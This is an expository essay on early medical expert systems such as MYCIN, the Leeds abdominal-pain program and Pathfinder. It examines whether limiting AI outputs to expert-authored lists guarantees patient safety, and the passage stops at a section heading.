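# Early medical expert systems and the safety of limiting AI outputs to expert-authored structure

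## The systems and the safety argument

A medical expert system is a computer program that uses knowledge recorded from human specialists to advise on diagnosis or treatment. Researchers built the best-known ones between the 1960s and the 1990s. Szolovits and Pauker recall in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that much of the motive was an expected shortage of well-trained doctors. A program with a specialist's knowledge could serve places the specialist could not reach.

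These programs could answer only with diagnoses or treatments that their builders had entered beforehand, so none could invent a disease or a drug. This restriction looks like a safety feature, and present-day proposals to confine AI systems to expert-approved material rest on the same idea. The early medical systems are a good test of how much safety it provides, because their builders evaluated them and doctors used some of them on real patients.

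### How the programs worked

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, describe an expert system as an AI program that offers expert-level solutions to complex problems, is understandable, and can easily take in new knowledge. Their example was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on treating infections. Its knowledge base stored medical facts and associations, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them to each patient. A doctor could therefore correct a medical rule without changing the engine. With this split, bad advice can come from a medically wrong rule even when the engine works correctly, or from rules that are individually sound but produce errors in combination. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, considered the second danger serious because people writing the rules must anticipate how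 every rule will interact with every other to get the behaviour they want.

In a rule-based system, most of the knowledge takes the form of IF-THEN rules, such as "if the evidence supports A and B, then the program may count that as evidence for C." The engine chains these rules together. MYCIN mostly worked backward from a goal. To find out about C, it looked for a rule that concluded C, then for rules that would establish that rule's IF part, and so on until it reached something the doctor could answer from the chart or the laboratory report. Buchanan and Shortliffe called these rules heuristics, meaning methods that often work quickly but are not guaranteed to work. They thought that few problems in medicine have exact procedures that are both practical and valid.

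The Bayesian family starts from probabilities. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, brought probability theory to the question of how doctors reason, and two years later Warner, Toronto and colleagues (1961), in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, turned the idea into a working method for congenital heart disease. For each disease $y_i$ on their list they recorded how common it was among patients sent to their laboratory, and how often each finding $x_j$ occurred in patients who had it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the disease given the findings:

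$$P(y_i \mid x) = \frac{P(y_i)\prod_j P(x_j \mid y_i)}{\sum_k P(y_k)\prod_j P(x_j \mid y_k)}$$

The multiplication assumes that, within any one disease, the findings occur independently of each other. The sum in the denominator includes only the listed diseases, so their probabilities add up to one even if the patient has a disease that isn't listed. Later systems used Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show how findings and diseases depend on one another, so their builders could drop the independence assumption where it was false. The builders still had to obtain the probabilities. For Pathfinder, a program covering more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes, one pathologist would have had to supply almost ten thousand probabilities even with independence assumed, according to Heckerman's memoir *Heckerthoughts* (2023).

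The main systems, dated by the start of the project or by an early publication, are these:

- 1961: the program of Warner and colleagues for congenital heart disease (Bayesian).
- 1971: the Leeds program for acute abdominal pain (Bayesian), on the dating of *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* (2013).
- 1971: INTERNIST-1, for the whole of internal medicine. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, traces its turn into QMR, a version for small computers, in the mid-1980s.
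- 1972: MYCIN (rule-based).
- 1976: the Present Illness Program, for working up a patient's first complaint.
- 1979: PUFF, for reading lung-function tests (rule-based).
- 1981: ONCOCIN, for managing cancer-treatment protocols (rule-based).
- 1985: Pathfinder (Bayesian), going by the first publication cited in Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*.

INTERNIST-1 and the Present Illness Program compared the patient's findings with stored disease profiles and ranked the diseases by a score. They do not fully belong to either family.

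### From a fixed list to a claim of safety

A closed output set is the complete list of outputs a system can give, fixed before the system is used on any patient. Warner and colleagues printed theirs, which had 33 categories, including "normal". The set can be much larger if a program combines drugs, doses and durations, but it is still closed because the system's authors set its limits in advance. They also decided which findings the system could take in (50 in the heart program) and how findings and outputs connect. The output set, the permitted findings and the connections between them make up the expert-authored structure.

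A safety guarantee, unlike a measured error rate, holds for every case that meets stated conditions. If a program gets 59 of 60 test cases right, that is evidence about similar cases, but it does not guarantee a correct result for the next patient. Engineers in hazardous industries seldom promise more than a low risk. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, wrote that no standard then in force could guarantee the safety of medical software. They recommended the usual target in power and aerospace engineering, a risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

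A closed output set seems to offer a way to do better. Experts can read a finite list from end to end and strike out whatever is dangerous, which nobody can do for a program that composes its answers freely. John Fox, who had worked on medical AI since the 1970s, gave a version of this reasoning in an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), in *John Fox on AI safety*. Simple household robots and hospital "nursebots", he thought, have so small a repertoire of behaviours that it should not be hard to make them safe "in most conceivable circumstances". That "most" keeps his claim short of a guarantee. To get all the way, the argument needs five conditions:

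1. Membership: every output belongs to the closed output set.
2. Selection: the system picks an output that suits the case as described to it.
3. Coverage: the authors provided for the case, or the system recognises that they did not.
4. Currency: the authored content is correct at the time and place of use.
5. Use: the data entered are true, and people act on the output as intended.

Therefore the output will not harm the patient.

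"Harm" has to mean harm that good care would have avoided, since even a well-chosen antibiotic has side effects. With that definition, the conclusion follows from the five conditions, but it is hard to show that they hold. A programmer can verify the membership condition from the software alone, by checking that the program cannot display anything outside the list. Whether the other four hold depends on facts about medicine, the patient or the people using the program.

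Antibiotic recommendations show why a system's knowledge has to be kept current. Buchanan and Shortliffe mention that 82% of the *E. coli* isolated at Stanford's hospital were sensitive to gentamicin, and that resistant strains of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas*, were increasing. A recommendation based on the Stanford figure could be wrong at a hospital across the country, or become wrong at Stanford within a few years, even if the program stayed the same.

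Coverage is harder to establish. Fox and Thomson point out that a high-quality system that works exactly as designed can still give bad advice when the patient has an unusual combination of conditions or the hospital lacks some resource. They also argue that nobody can prove a computer's medical knowledge clinically complete or objectively correct, even in principle, because it can only capture the current state of professional opinion. If they are right, checking the program itself cannot establish its coverage or show that its knowledge is current.

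### Why membership is not enough

An experiment on Pathfinder shows that limiting a program to an expert's list of diseases does not ensure that it picks the right one. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, a paper from about 1990 reissued in 2013, Ng and Abramson ran the program on 60 classic cases with known diagnoses. With the expert's own probabilities, it ranked the correct disease first in 98.3% of cases. Ng and Abramson then added random noise to the probabilities linking findings to diseases but left the list of diseases unchanged. Under the worst of the seven kinds of noise they tried, accuracy fell to 32.7%, although every wrong answer was still a disease on the list.

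These percentages are weak evidence of how Pathfinder would perform in practice, because 60 textbook cases are an easy test and no hospital would use a program with scrambled numbers. But they do separate the two conditions, since the output set stayed the same while the quality of the choice collapsed. In the one case that the unaltered program got wrong, its first choice led the second by 0.82 in probability, more than the average of 0.79 among its correct answers, so a doctor looking at the screen would have had no hint of the error.

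Penicillin is the plainest example for treatment. Penicillins are on every standard list of approved drugs, including the World Health Organization's model list, *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025*, but a single dose can kill someone with a severe allergy. *Reducing prescribing errors*, by New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner, describes an 80-year-old woman whose clinicians gave her Augmentin, which contains a penicillin, although her records documented such an allergy. She died of the reaction. No expert system was involved, but a program that recommended Augmentin to her would have satisfied membership and failed on selection, because the drug did not suit a case description that included the allergy.

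The obvious fix, a rule that blocks penicillins for allergic patients, works only when the patient's record is accurate. The Pharmaceutical Journal, in *Coroner issues warning after fatal penicillin treatment* (2025), reports the death of a patient in Wolverhampton who had received a penicillin-based antibiotic. Her family doctor's records noted the allergy, but the hospital's admission records listed no known drug allergies. A blocking rule that relied on the admission records would not have been triggered.

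Fixing the list of possible inputs does not close this gap either. *Patient death from penicillin allergy error triggers records review* (Wilkinson, 2025) describes how staff in England clicked the wrong item in a drop-down menu and recorded patients' penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. A three-year review found 315 incidents, and at least one patient died. Both menu items were valid entries, but the one staff selected was false for the patient. Neither membership nor a faultless selection rule can make up for this failure of the use condition.

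### A list of harmless items

A defender of the closed list might remove penicillin and similar treatments from it. Suppose a program can output only advice such as "rest at home" and "sip some water", and that none of its outputs has ever injured anyone. Selection then seems unnecessary, since even a random choice would be safe.

Suppose someone with early signs of bacterial meningitis consults the system and it outputs "rest at home". The advice itself does no damage, but the delay in treatment can. Buchanan and Shortliffe note that a laboratory often needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism, and that a patient may be too ill to wait that long before starting drugs. For the same reason, MYCIN proposed treatment for any strongly suspected infection. As Szolovits and Pauker explain, the risk of leaving a serious infection untreated typically far outweighs the risk of the treatment.

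Advice can hurt a patient in two ways. Harm by a wrong output occurs when following the advice causes the injury, as when a patient allergic to penicillin is given it. Harm by omission occurs when the patient suffers because the advice left out something they needed. Fox and Thomson made nearly the same distinction when they classified medical software by risk. Their highest level covers programs that might recommend a drug the patient must not have. The next level down covers programs whose advice creates no hazard but may neglect a condition that needs treatment.

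If this patient was about to leave for the hospital and stayed home because of the program's advice, the advice did harm, because the patient lost hours in which treatment might have worked. A sceptic could answer that the meningitis harmed the patient and the program merely failed to help, but that is true only if the patient would have stayed home anyway. People consult an advice program in order to act on its advice, so it is hard to dismiss the harmful case as a fluke.

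The list might also contain "go to hospital now". If the program gives that output to everyone, it avoids most of the omissions but is no longer useful, because it sends people with colds to hospital too. (MYCIN's builders meant it to stand in for infectious-disease experts who were unavailable or inaccessible.) If the program gives that output to some people and "rest at home" to others, it is choosing between them, and the selection condition applies again. A list of harmless items is exempt from that condition only if one item on it is good enough for every patient who will ever use the program.

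Correct inference does not always prevent this kind of harm. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of influenza and a 10% chance of meningitis. A program that outputs the most likely disease will name influenza. Its probabilities may be exactly right, but the 10% chance of meningitis should decide the next step. Critics were already calling for limits on unsupervised systems in safety-critical work when Fox (1990), in *Safe expert systems*, made the general point that inference is only part of making a decision, which also requires weighing the consequences of each possible action.

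### What membership does exclude

A closed output set rules out some harms completely. The program cannot recommend a drug that does not exist, or a dose above a fixed ceiling if its authors wrote that ceiling into the set. It also cannot recommend a real drug that they deliberately left out. Buchanan and Shortliffe give the example of dactinomycin, an antibiotic too toxic for treating infections. These safety guarantees hold for every patient, however badly the rest of the system performs.

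Such outputs are wrong for every patient, so the authors can remove them without knowing who the patient is. The list does not reliably prevent harm when the danger depends on the patient. For example, a dose under the ceiling may be fine for most adults but too much for someone with failing kidneys.

A 1972 audit, which Buchanan and Shortliffe cite as part of the case for building MYCIN, gives some idea of how many prescribing errors fixed limits on drug and dose could catch. An expert panel reviewed antibiotic treatment at a 500-bed community hospital and found 112 patients who needed an antimicrobial drug but were treated irrationally, often for more than one reason. In 62.5% of them the drug was wrong for the condition, in 7.1% the patient had a contraindication, and in 2.7% the patient was allergic to the drug. None of the panel's reasons was that the drug did not exist. A fixed maximum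 dose could have caught at most the 18.7% with a wrong dose, and some of those doses may have been too low. Because doctors rarely invent drugs, the audit will understate how useful it is to check drugs against an expert-written list when a program could invent them.

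## How MYCIN chose from a fixed list, and how well

MYCIN is useful for studying the selection condition because its builders formally compared its choices with those of specialists, which few builders of early expert systems did. They also described its reasoning in enough detail to show where a choice could go wrong.

### Working back from a goal

MYCIN held a list of 120 organisms that might be causing an infection. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of its builders' book on the project, explains that rules connected evidence directly to only 25 of these. The program reached the rest through tables or through organisms found in the patient's earlier cultures. The knowledge base contained 450 rules and about 1,000 facts in tables. The program could have asked for evidence about each organism in turn, but the builders thought this would make the consultation tiresome without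 changing the diagnoses, so they had it work backward from a goal.

Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, traces the steps of a consultation. Each one started from a single "goal rule": if some organism needs treatment, list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To apply it, the program had to find out whether there was such an organism. Under another rule, organisms associated with significant disease needed treatment, so the program had to determine whether this patient's organism was significant. Under a further rule, an organism was probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood. No rule could work out where the sample had come from, so the program asked the doctor. But for laboratory results, it asked the doctor first and used rules only if the doctor typed "unknown".

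van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints parts of a consultation about Fred Braun, a 55-year-old man whose blood culture had grown an organism that the laboratory had not yet identified. The doctor entered that it was rod-shaped and gram-negative (a staining result that separates two broad classes of bacteria). The doctor also thought it had entered the blood from the gut, and rated that answer 6 out of 10. After some 50 questions the program printed four candidates: *E. coli*, *Enterobacter* and two entries for *Klebsiella*. It recommended a single drug to cover all four, gentamicin, at 119 mg every eight hours for ten days.

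One question was whether Braun was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor answered no. Fagan, Shortliffe and Buchanan (1980), in *Computer-Based Medical Decision Making*, quote a rule that requires a "yes": if a compromised host has a significant blood infection that came from the gut, treatment should also cover *Bacteroides*. Shortliffe does not list gentamicin among the drugs for *Bacteroides*, so a "yes" would probably have changed the prescription.

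### Adding up the evidence

Most rules left their conclusions uncertain. Each carried a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 supplied by an expert. A value of +1 means that the conclusion is certainly true, −1 that it is certainly false, and 0 that the evidence favours neither. One rule, for example, concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that an organism belongs to the enterobacteria if it is gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in oxygen. In Shortliffe's example, these three facts have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The program takes the lowest, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48. If any of the three had been 0.2 or less, the program would not have applied the rule.

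If a second rule supports the same conclusion, the program combines the two positive values $X$ and $Y$ like this:

$$Z = X + Y(1 - X)$$

Suppose one rule supports *Streptococcus* at 0.7 and another at 0.4. The first leaves a gap of 0.3 below certainty. The second closes 40% of that gap, adding 0.12 for a total of 0.82. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the total can never exceed 1.

Every supporting rule raises a hypothesis's certainty score, however weak the rule is. Ten rules at 0.37 leave the score only $0.63^{10}$, or about 0.01, below the maximum of 1, which puts it at 0.99. MYCIN's scale labeled each of those rules "weakly suggestive", the term for anything under 0.4. The builders acknowledged this problem in *Major Lessons from This Work*, writing that if many rules apply at once, small pieces of evidence eventually raise every hypothesis to 0.99 and the program can no longer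 tell strong candidates from weak ones.

Ten weak clues might justify that much confidence if they were independent, but often they are not. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so a patient with one is likely to have the other. The builders had deliberately written overlapping rules so that the program could still reach a diagnosis if one test result was missing. When all the results were available, the program had no safeguard against counting the same information several times. The rule writers had to compensate by hand, merging related clues into a single rule or lowering their certainty factors, which the builders called "not entirely satisfactory".

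The team argued about weak clues in 1976, in an exchange of messages that *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had given some of them values as low as 0.05 or 0.1. His colleague Carli Scott defended this, arguing that clinicians also accumulate small signs until they have enough to act on. With the formula above, two clues at 0.1 give 0.19, just short of the 0.2 the program required to treat a hypothesis as known. A third brings the total to 0.27. Bill Clancey objected that clues may each make sense alone but not in combination. An expert who saw them together might ask why the patient had been given a certain drug, whereas the program would only combine the numbers.

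According to the same chapter, the drift towards certainty never became a serious problem with infectious diseases, which is believable because only one rule bore on most conclusions. The builders report that a related fault did occasionally lead MYCIN to wrong inferences. Until about 1977, the program totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules could produce a total of 0.999, and a single opposing rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, below the threshold. Van Melle's replacement formula divides the difference by one minus the smaller of the two values, which in this example leaves the hypothesis above 0.99. The same organisms and rules could therefore give opposite results depending on a formula that no medical expert had written.

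### What the numbers measured

Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, raised a more basic objection. By the builders' definition, a positive certainty factor measures how far the evidence $e$ raises the probability of a hypothesis $h$, as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$CF = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

Suppose the evidence raises the probability of hypothesis A from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of hypothesis B from 0.2 to 0.8 (both can be true of the same patient). A's probability rises by half of the most it could have risen, so A gets a certainty factor of 0.5. B's rises by three-quarters of the most it could have risen, so B gets 0.75. A program that ranks by certainty factor will put B first even though A is more probable.

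Adams noted that this cannot happen if all the hypotheses start out equally probable. MYCIN's builders offered a similar defence, that each organism has a small starting probability because there are so many on the list. They conceded that this defence doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must start at 0.5 or more.

Adams also showed that the combining formula follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent, but that experts then can't choose the number for each rule separately. For example, if a hypothesis has a starting probability of 1 in 11 and the first clue has a value of 0.7, the second can have a value of no more than about 0.04, or the probability would rise above 1. The experts who wrote MYCIN's rules did not work under this restriction. A later paper, *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found that the original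 definition of the numbers was inconsistent with the formulas that combined them.

The builders eventually stopped claiming that certainty factors measured only belief, because they had let the experts mix in the danger of leaving an organism untreated. One rule suggests treating burn patients for *Pseudomonas* and leaves out several other organisms that can also infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics. This partly solves the problem of the patient who probably has influenza but might have meningitis, since a less likely but dangerous cause can still score high enough to be treated. But a doctor who sees a high score can't tell whether the organism is probable or merely too dangerous to ignore.

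MYCIN's drug recommendations were fairly stable even when its certainty factors were made less precise. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that in 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the certainty factors in the rules to coarser and coarser scales. When they rounded to thirds, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases but the treatment in only one. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. A single drug often works against several organisms, so MYCIN could misidentify the organism and still recommend a suitable drug. The experiment measured changes in the output, but not whether the original prescriptions were right.

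### From organisms to drugs

A separate procedure chose the treatment. In the early version that Shortliffe describes, the program had a list of drugs for each organism, with the probability that a sample isolated at Stanford's hospital would be sensitive to each drug. For *Pseudomonas*, the figures were 0.96 for colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin, 0.65 for carbenicillin and 0.64 for sulfisoxazole. If the laboratory had tested the patient's own organism, its results replaced the hospital's figures. The team had to revise such lists as new drugs appeared.

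The program treated drugs within 0.05 of each other as nearly equal. Among these, it checked whether the patient was already taking one, and then how the experts had ranked them for effectiveness on a scale from 1 to 10. This put gentamicin first for *Pseudomonas*. Next it tried to reduce the number of drugs by finding one that would cover more than one of the suspected organisms.

The program then checked the chosen drugs against the patient's allergies, age and site of infection. Its rules discouraged tetracycline for young children, ruled out erythromycin and several other drugs for meningitis, and prevented the program from recommending carbenicillin on its own. The doctor often had to answer further questions for these checks. If a drug failed, the program ranked the remaining drugs again and checked the new first choice, repeating this until every drug in the recommendation had passed.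 This step should have prevented harm to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy.

Other considerations could override the check, because contraindications had certainty factors too. The tetracycline rule, for example, had a factor of 0.8 rather than 1. Shortliffe acknowledges that the program could recommend a drug that was "only mildly contraindicated" if the other considerations strongly favoured it. Doctors make the same trade-off when a severe infection leaves them few options, so this may well have been good medicine. But the step most like a safety barrier still worked by weighing evidence, so a badly chosen number could tip the result there too.

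MYCIN also ranked drugs in ordinary program code. An expert reading the rules would not have found the ranking there, and the program could not explain it well to a doctor who asked. The team later rewrote this part to bring it closer to the rest of the system.

### Too many outputs to read

Experts could easily read through MYCIN's list of 120 organisms. But the program's conclusion about a patient was a set of organisms to treat, and the builders supposed in *Major Lessons from This Work* that it might contain six. The number of ways to choose 6 organisms from 120 is

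$$\binom{120}{6} = 3{,}652{,}745{,}460,$$

or about 3.7 billion. The builders themselves gave the figure as roughly $10^9$ and pointed out that many combinations are medically implausible. Suppose that only one in a thousand is plausible. That still leaves over 3.6 million, and an expert who spent one minute on each would need about 30 years of full-time work. Each set then leads to a choice of drugs, with doses that depend on the patient's weight and kidney function.

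Experts reviewed the names, the rules and the tables, and watched how the program handled sample patients, but no expert reviewed every possible output. Every organism and drug in every combination still comes from the lists. But if nobody can inspect the combinations in advance, the only way to find out how well the program picks among them is to test it on cases.

### Comparing the program with specialists

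*The Problem of Evaluation* describes the team's three evaluations of MYCIN. In the first, from 1974, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed the program's advice on patients with bacteria in the blood. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from other centres, did the same using the charts of 15 patients. The approval rate was about 75% both times.

This disappointed the builders, who had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before any clinical use. But they had no comparable figure for human doctors. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and one wrote that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

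The third evaluation removed both weaknesses. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods select ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. They had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous disease. The physicians and the program worked from the same written summaries, which stopped where treatment began. Nobody modified the program for the test.

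Each case received ten prescriptions, one each from MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a senior infectious disease fellow, a resident, a medical student, and the doctors who had actually treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, judged them. Each specialist first wrote down what they would have prescribed, then rated each of the ten as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that a computer had produced any of them.

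| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
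| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, so MYCIN did better than the typical specialist at a leading hospital. It beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, far too small a lead to show that it was the better prescriber. Yu and colleagues' statistical test rules out that all ten prescribers were equally good, but the wide gap between MYCIN and the student could account for that result.

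MYCIN's prescription failed to get majority support in three cases, and in all three it was penicillin alone. In one case, four evaluators had also chosen penicillin, while the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory identified the organism. In the other two, most evaluators preferred a combination of drugs. Penicillin was on the list and would have worked against the organism in each case. The experts disagreed about how much to guard against other organisms while the cause was still uncertain.

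The last column of the table is the study's closest measure of danger. MYCIN never left a treatable pathogen uncovered, whereas five of the human prescribers did so at least once. A prescriber can also avoid such misses by giving every patient several broad-spectrum drugs, much as a program could avoid omissions by sending everyone to hospital. The treating doctors came close to this, giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN's result is an achievement because Yu and colleagues found it more selective.

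But five of the seven human misses involved one patient with tuberculous meningitis. A week of headaches and other symptoms before admission was a subtle clue to the diagnosis, and the program checked for such risk factors every time. Without that patient, the nine human prescribers together would have missed only two pathogens.

Yu and colleagues said the study's main limitation was its small number of cases. They used only ten because each evaluator had to judge 100 prescriptions. Ten cases can't establish a low rate of dangerous errors. A program that missed a treatable pathogen in one patient out of five would have about an 11% chance of making no such error in ten patients. Yu and colleagues mention further testing on several hundred cases, which they say confirmed the program's competence, but they did not report it in as much detail.

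All ten patients also had a disease for which the team had written rules, so the study did not test how the program would handle other patients. Because MYCIN was never used on the wards, nobody could measure what happened to patients whose doctors followed its advice.

### When the specialists disagree

The evaluators used "not acceptable" for anything they considered inappropriate, whether or not it was harmful, and they applied it to each other's preferences as well. MYCIN's 65% approval rate therefore doesn't show that the program would have harmed a patient in the remaining third or so of its attempts.

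Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings in 1979, and *The Problem of Evaluation* gives the results. On average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. If they had approved the same overall share of prescriptions at random, they would have agreed about half the time. The evaluators did not reach a two-thirds majority either way on 53 of the 100 prescriptions.

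Letsinger looked for a less troubling explanation of the disagreement. It was not concentrated in a few odd cases or a few prescribers. Some evaluators were stricter than others, but this did not predict who disagreed with whom, and they showed only a slight tendency to form schools of thought. Carelessness explains little of it. In 15 of the 800 ratings, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to his own recommendation, and in another 22 an evaluator rated identical treatments differently. Some of these inconsistencies may have been reactions to the doses, which the evaluators could see but were supposed to ignore.

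Letsinger also scored each evaluator's own recommendations by the opinions of the other seven. The evaluators averaged 69.9%. Half of them scored higher than all ten original prescribers, including MYCIN, so the program had not reached the level of the best national experts. But even those experts had a fair share of their prescriptions rejected by their peers. The builders concluded that their original target of 90% may have been unrealistic for anyone.

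MYCIN's builders counted it as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. They had considered more objective standards that might have avoided the disagreement, such as the organism that the laboratory finally identified or whether the patient recovered, but neither reliably shows whether the advice was sound. A program may sensibly cover the four most likely organisms when the cause is a rare fifth one that no expert expected. Patients who receive the best available treatment sometimes die of an overwhelming infection, and others recover on the wrong antibiotic.

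This standard works for comparing a program with doctors, but it cannot support a safety guarantee, because in roughly half of these judgments the specialists could not agree whether the output suited the case. In one case, two of the eight evaluators rejected MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis drugs, although the majority agreed with it. This was probably the patient who turned out to have tuberculous meningitis, and if so, the two evaluators rejected a treatment that would have worked. Better rules would not remove this difficulty, because the experts who would have to approve them disagree with one another.

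In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders said they could not prove that its conclusions were correct "because the heuristics carry no guarantees". They said they could only show by experiment how experts judged those conclusions.

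## Bayesian diagnosis from a fixed list of diseases

MYCIN's evaluators could compare its prescriptions only with each other's opinions, but a surgeon who operates for suspected appendicitis can check the diagnosis by looking at the appendix. This was one reason F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon and researcher at the University of Leeds, chose sudden abdominal pain as the subject of a diagnostic program around 1970. The complaint was also common, and doctors diagnosed it mainly by asking questions and examining the patient. Seven categories covered about 97% of cases: appendicitis, diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), perforated ulcer, inflamed gallbladder, blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, and "non-specific abdominal pain", which mostly meant pain with no identified cause.

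The program gave each of the seven diseases a probability. Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, these numbers followed the ordinary rules of probability, so anyone could check them against what happened to the patients.

### Weighing the findings

Like the heart program of Warner and colleagues, the Leeds program used Bayes' rule, also called Bayes' theorem. With only two diseases, A and B, it is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

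$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how common the diseases are, and the second compares how often each one produces the finding $x$.

In the first Leeds trial, 85 patients had appendicitis and 149 had non-specific pain, so the odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain before any examination were 85 to 149, or 0.57. Suppose a finding occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain. Because it is three times as common in appendicitis, its presence triples the odds to 1.71. A second finding that is twice as common in appendicitis doubles them to 3.42. If appendicitis and non-specific pain were the only possible diagnoses, the probability of appendicitis would then be 77%.

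Multiplying the ratios assumes only that the two findings are independent among patients with the same disease. They may still be correlated across all the hospital's patients, because appendicitis tends to cause both, and the formula allows for that.

Suppose that every patient with the first finding also has the second, because both are signs of the same inflammation. The second finding then adds no information, so the right answer is 63%, but the program would still report 77%. This is the double counting that MYCIN's rule writers tried to prevent by hand. Often it only makes the most likely disease seem even more likely, but it can also change the order. A single finding that is 1.5 times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain gives odds of 0.86, so non-specific pain is still more likely. If doctors enter that finding twice under different names, the odds rise to 1.28 and the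 program ranks appendicitis first.

### The doctors' list and the patients' numbers

Doctors decided which diseases and findings the Leeds program would include. Hasman reports in a 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, that de Dombal's team tested every candidate finding to see whether different clinicians would record it the same way. The team dropped the findings that clinicians interpreted differently and wrote exact definitions for the rest.

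The probabilities came from a survey of a large number of patient records. This took a lot of work, and several researchers at the time thought it unnecessary because an experienced doctor could estimate how often appendicitis causes a given symptom.

The Leeds team tested this idea in 1972 by replacing the program's recorded frequencies with clinicians' estimates of the probabilities and comparing the two versions. The program did significantly worse with the estimates, according to Hasman, and the team concluded that large surveys were still necessary.

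This result is better evidence about the selection condition than the Pathfinder experiment with random noise, because asking specialists for probabilities is a normal way to build an expert system. Using specialists' estimates of the probabilities was enough to make the choices worse, even though the list of diseases, the findings and the formula stayed the same.

### When the disease is not on the list

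Imagine a program with only two diseases on its list. Disease A accounts for 60% of patients and disease B for 40%. A patient arrives with a set of findings that A would produce with probability 0.02 and B with probability 0.001. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.02}{0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.012}{0.0124} \approx 0.97$$

The program reports A at 97%. This means A explains the findings much better than B does, but a doctor can't tell from the figure whether A explains them well. If both diseases fitted the findings a thousand times worse, at 0.00002 and 0.000001, the program would still report 97%.

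Suppose the builders left out a third disease, C, which accounts for 5% of patients and produces these findings half the time. Adding C to the list, and reducing the shares of A and B to 57% and 38% to make room, changes the probabilities to 31% for A, 1% for B and 68% for C. The arithmetic is correct in both versions, but omitting C raises the probability of A from about one in three to near certainty.

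The denominator (0.0124 in the example) is the probability of the findings if the list is complete, so a program could warn users when it is small, although a low value does not prove that a disease is missing from the list. Suppose a patient has 20 findings, each of which occurs in 80% of people with the disease. This is a textbook case, yet if the findings are independent, the probability of having all 20 is $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.01. A useful warning would have to compare each patient's denominator with what is typical for the disease and the number of findings entered.

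Like the two-disease example, Pathfinder assumed that every patient has exactly one of the candidate diseases, as Ng and Abramson note. Two of its builders, Heckerman and Nathwani, defended this assumption in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (1991). They argued that its list of more than 60 diseases was wide enough to treat as complete. They also argued that when a patient has two lymph-node diseases, these almost always appear in different nodes or in different parts of one node, so a pathologist can diagnose each separately. Both arguments are specific to lymph nodes and don't apply to a patient with abdominal pain.

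In the first Leeds trial, eight of the 304 patients had a condition outside the seven headings, such as bleeding ovarian cysts, a perforated bowel cancer or a ruptured blood clot under the surface of the spleen. All eight were among the sickest patients and needed urgent surgery. Even a program that always picked the best available heading could not have been right in more than 97.4% of cases.

### The first Leeds trial

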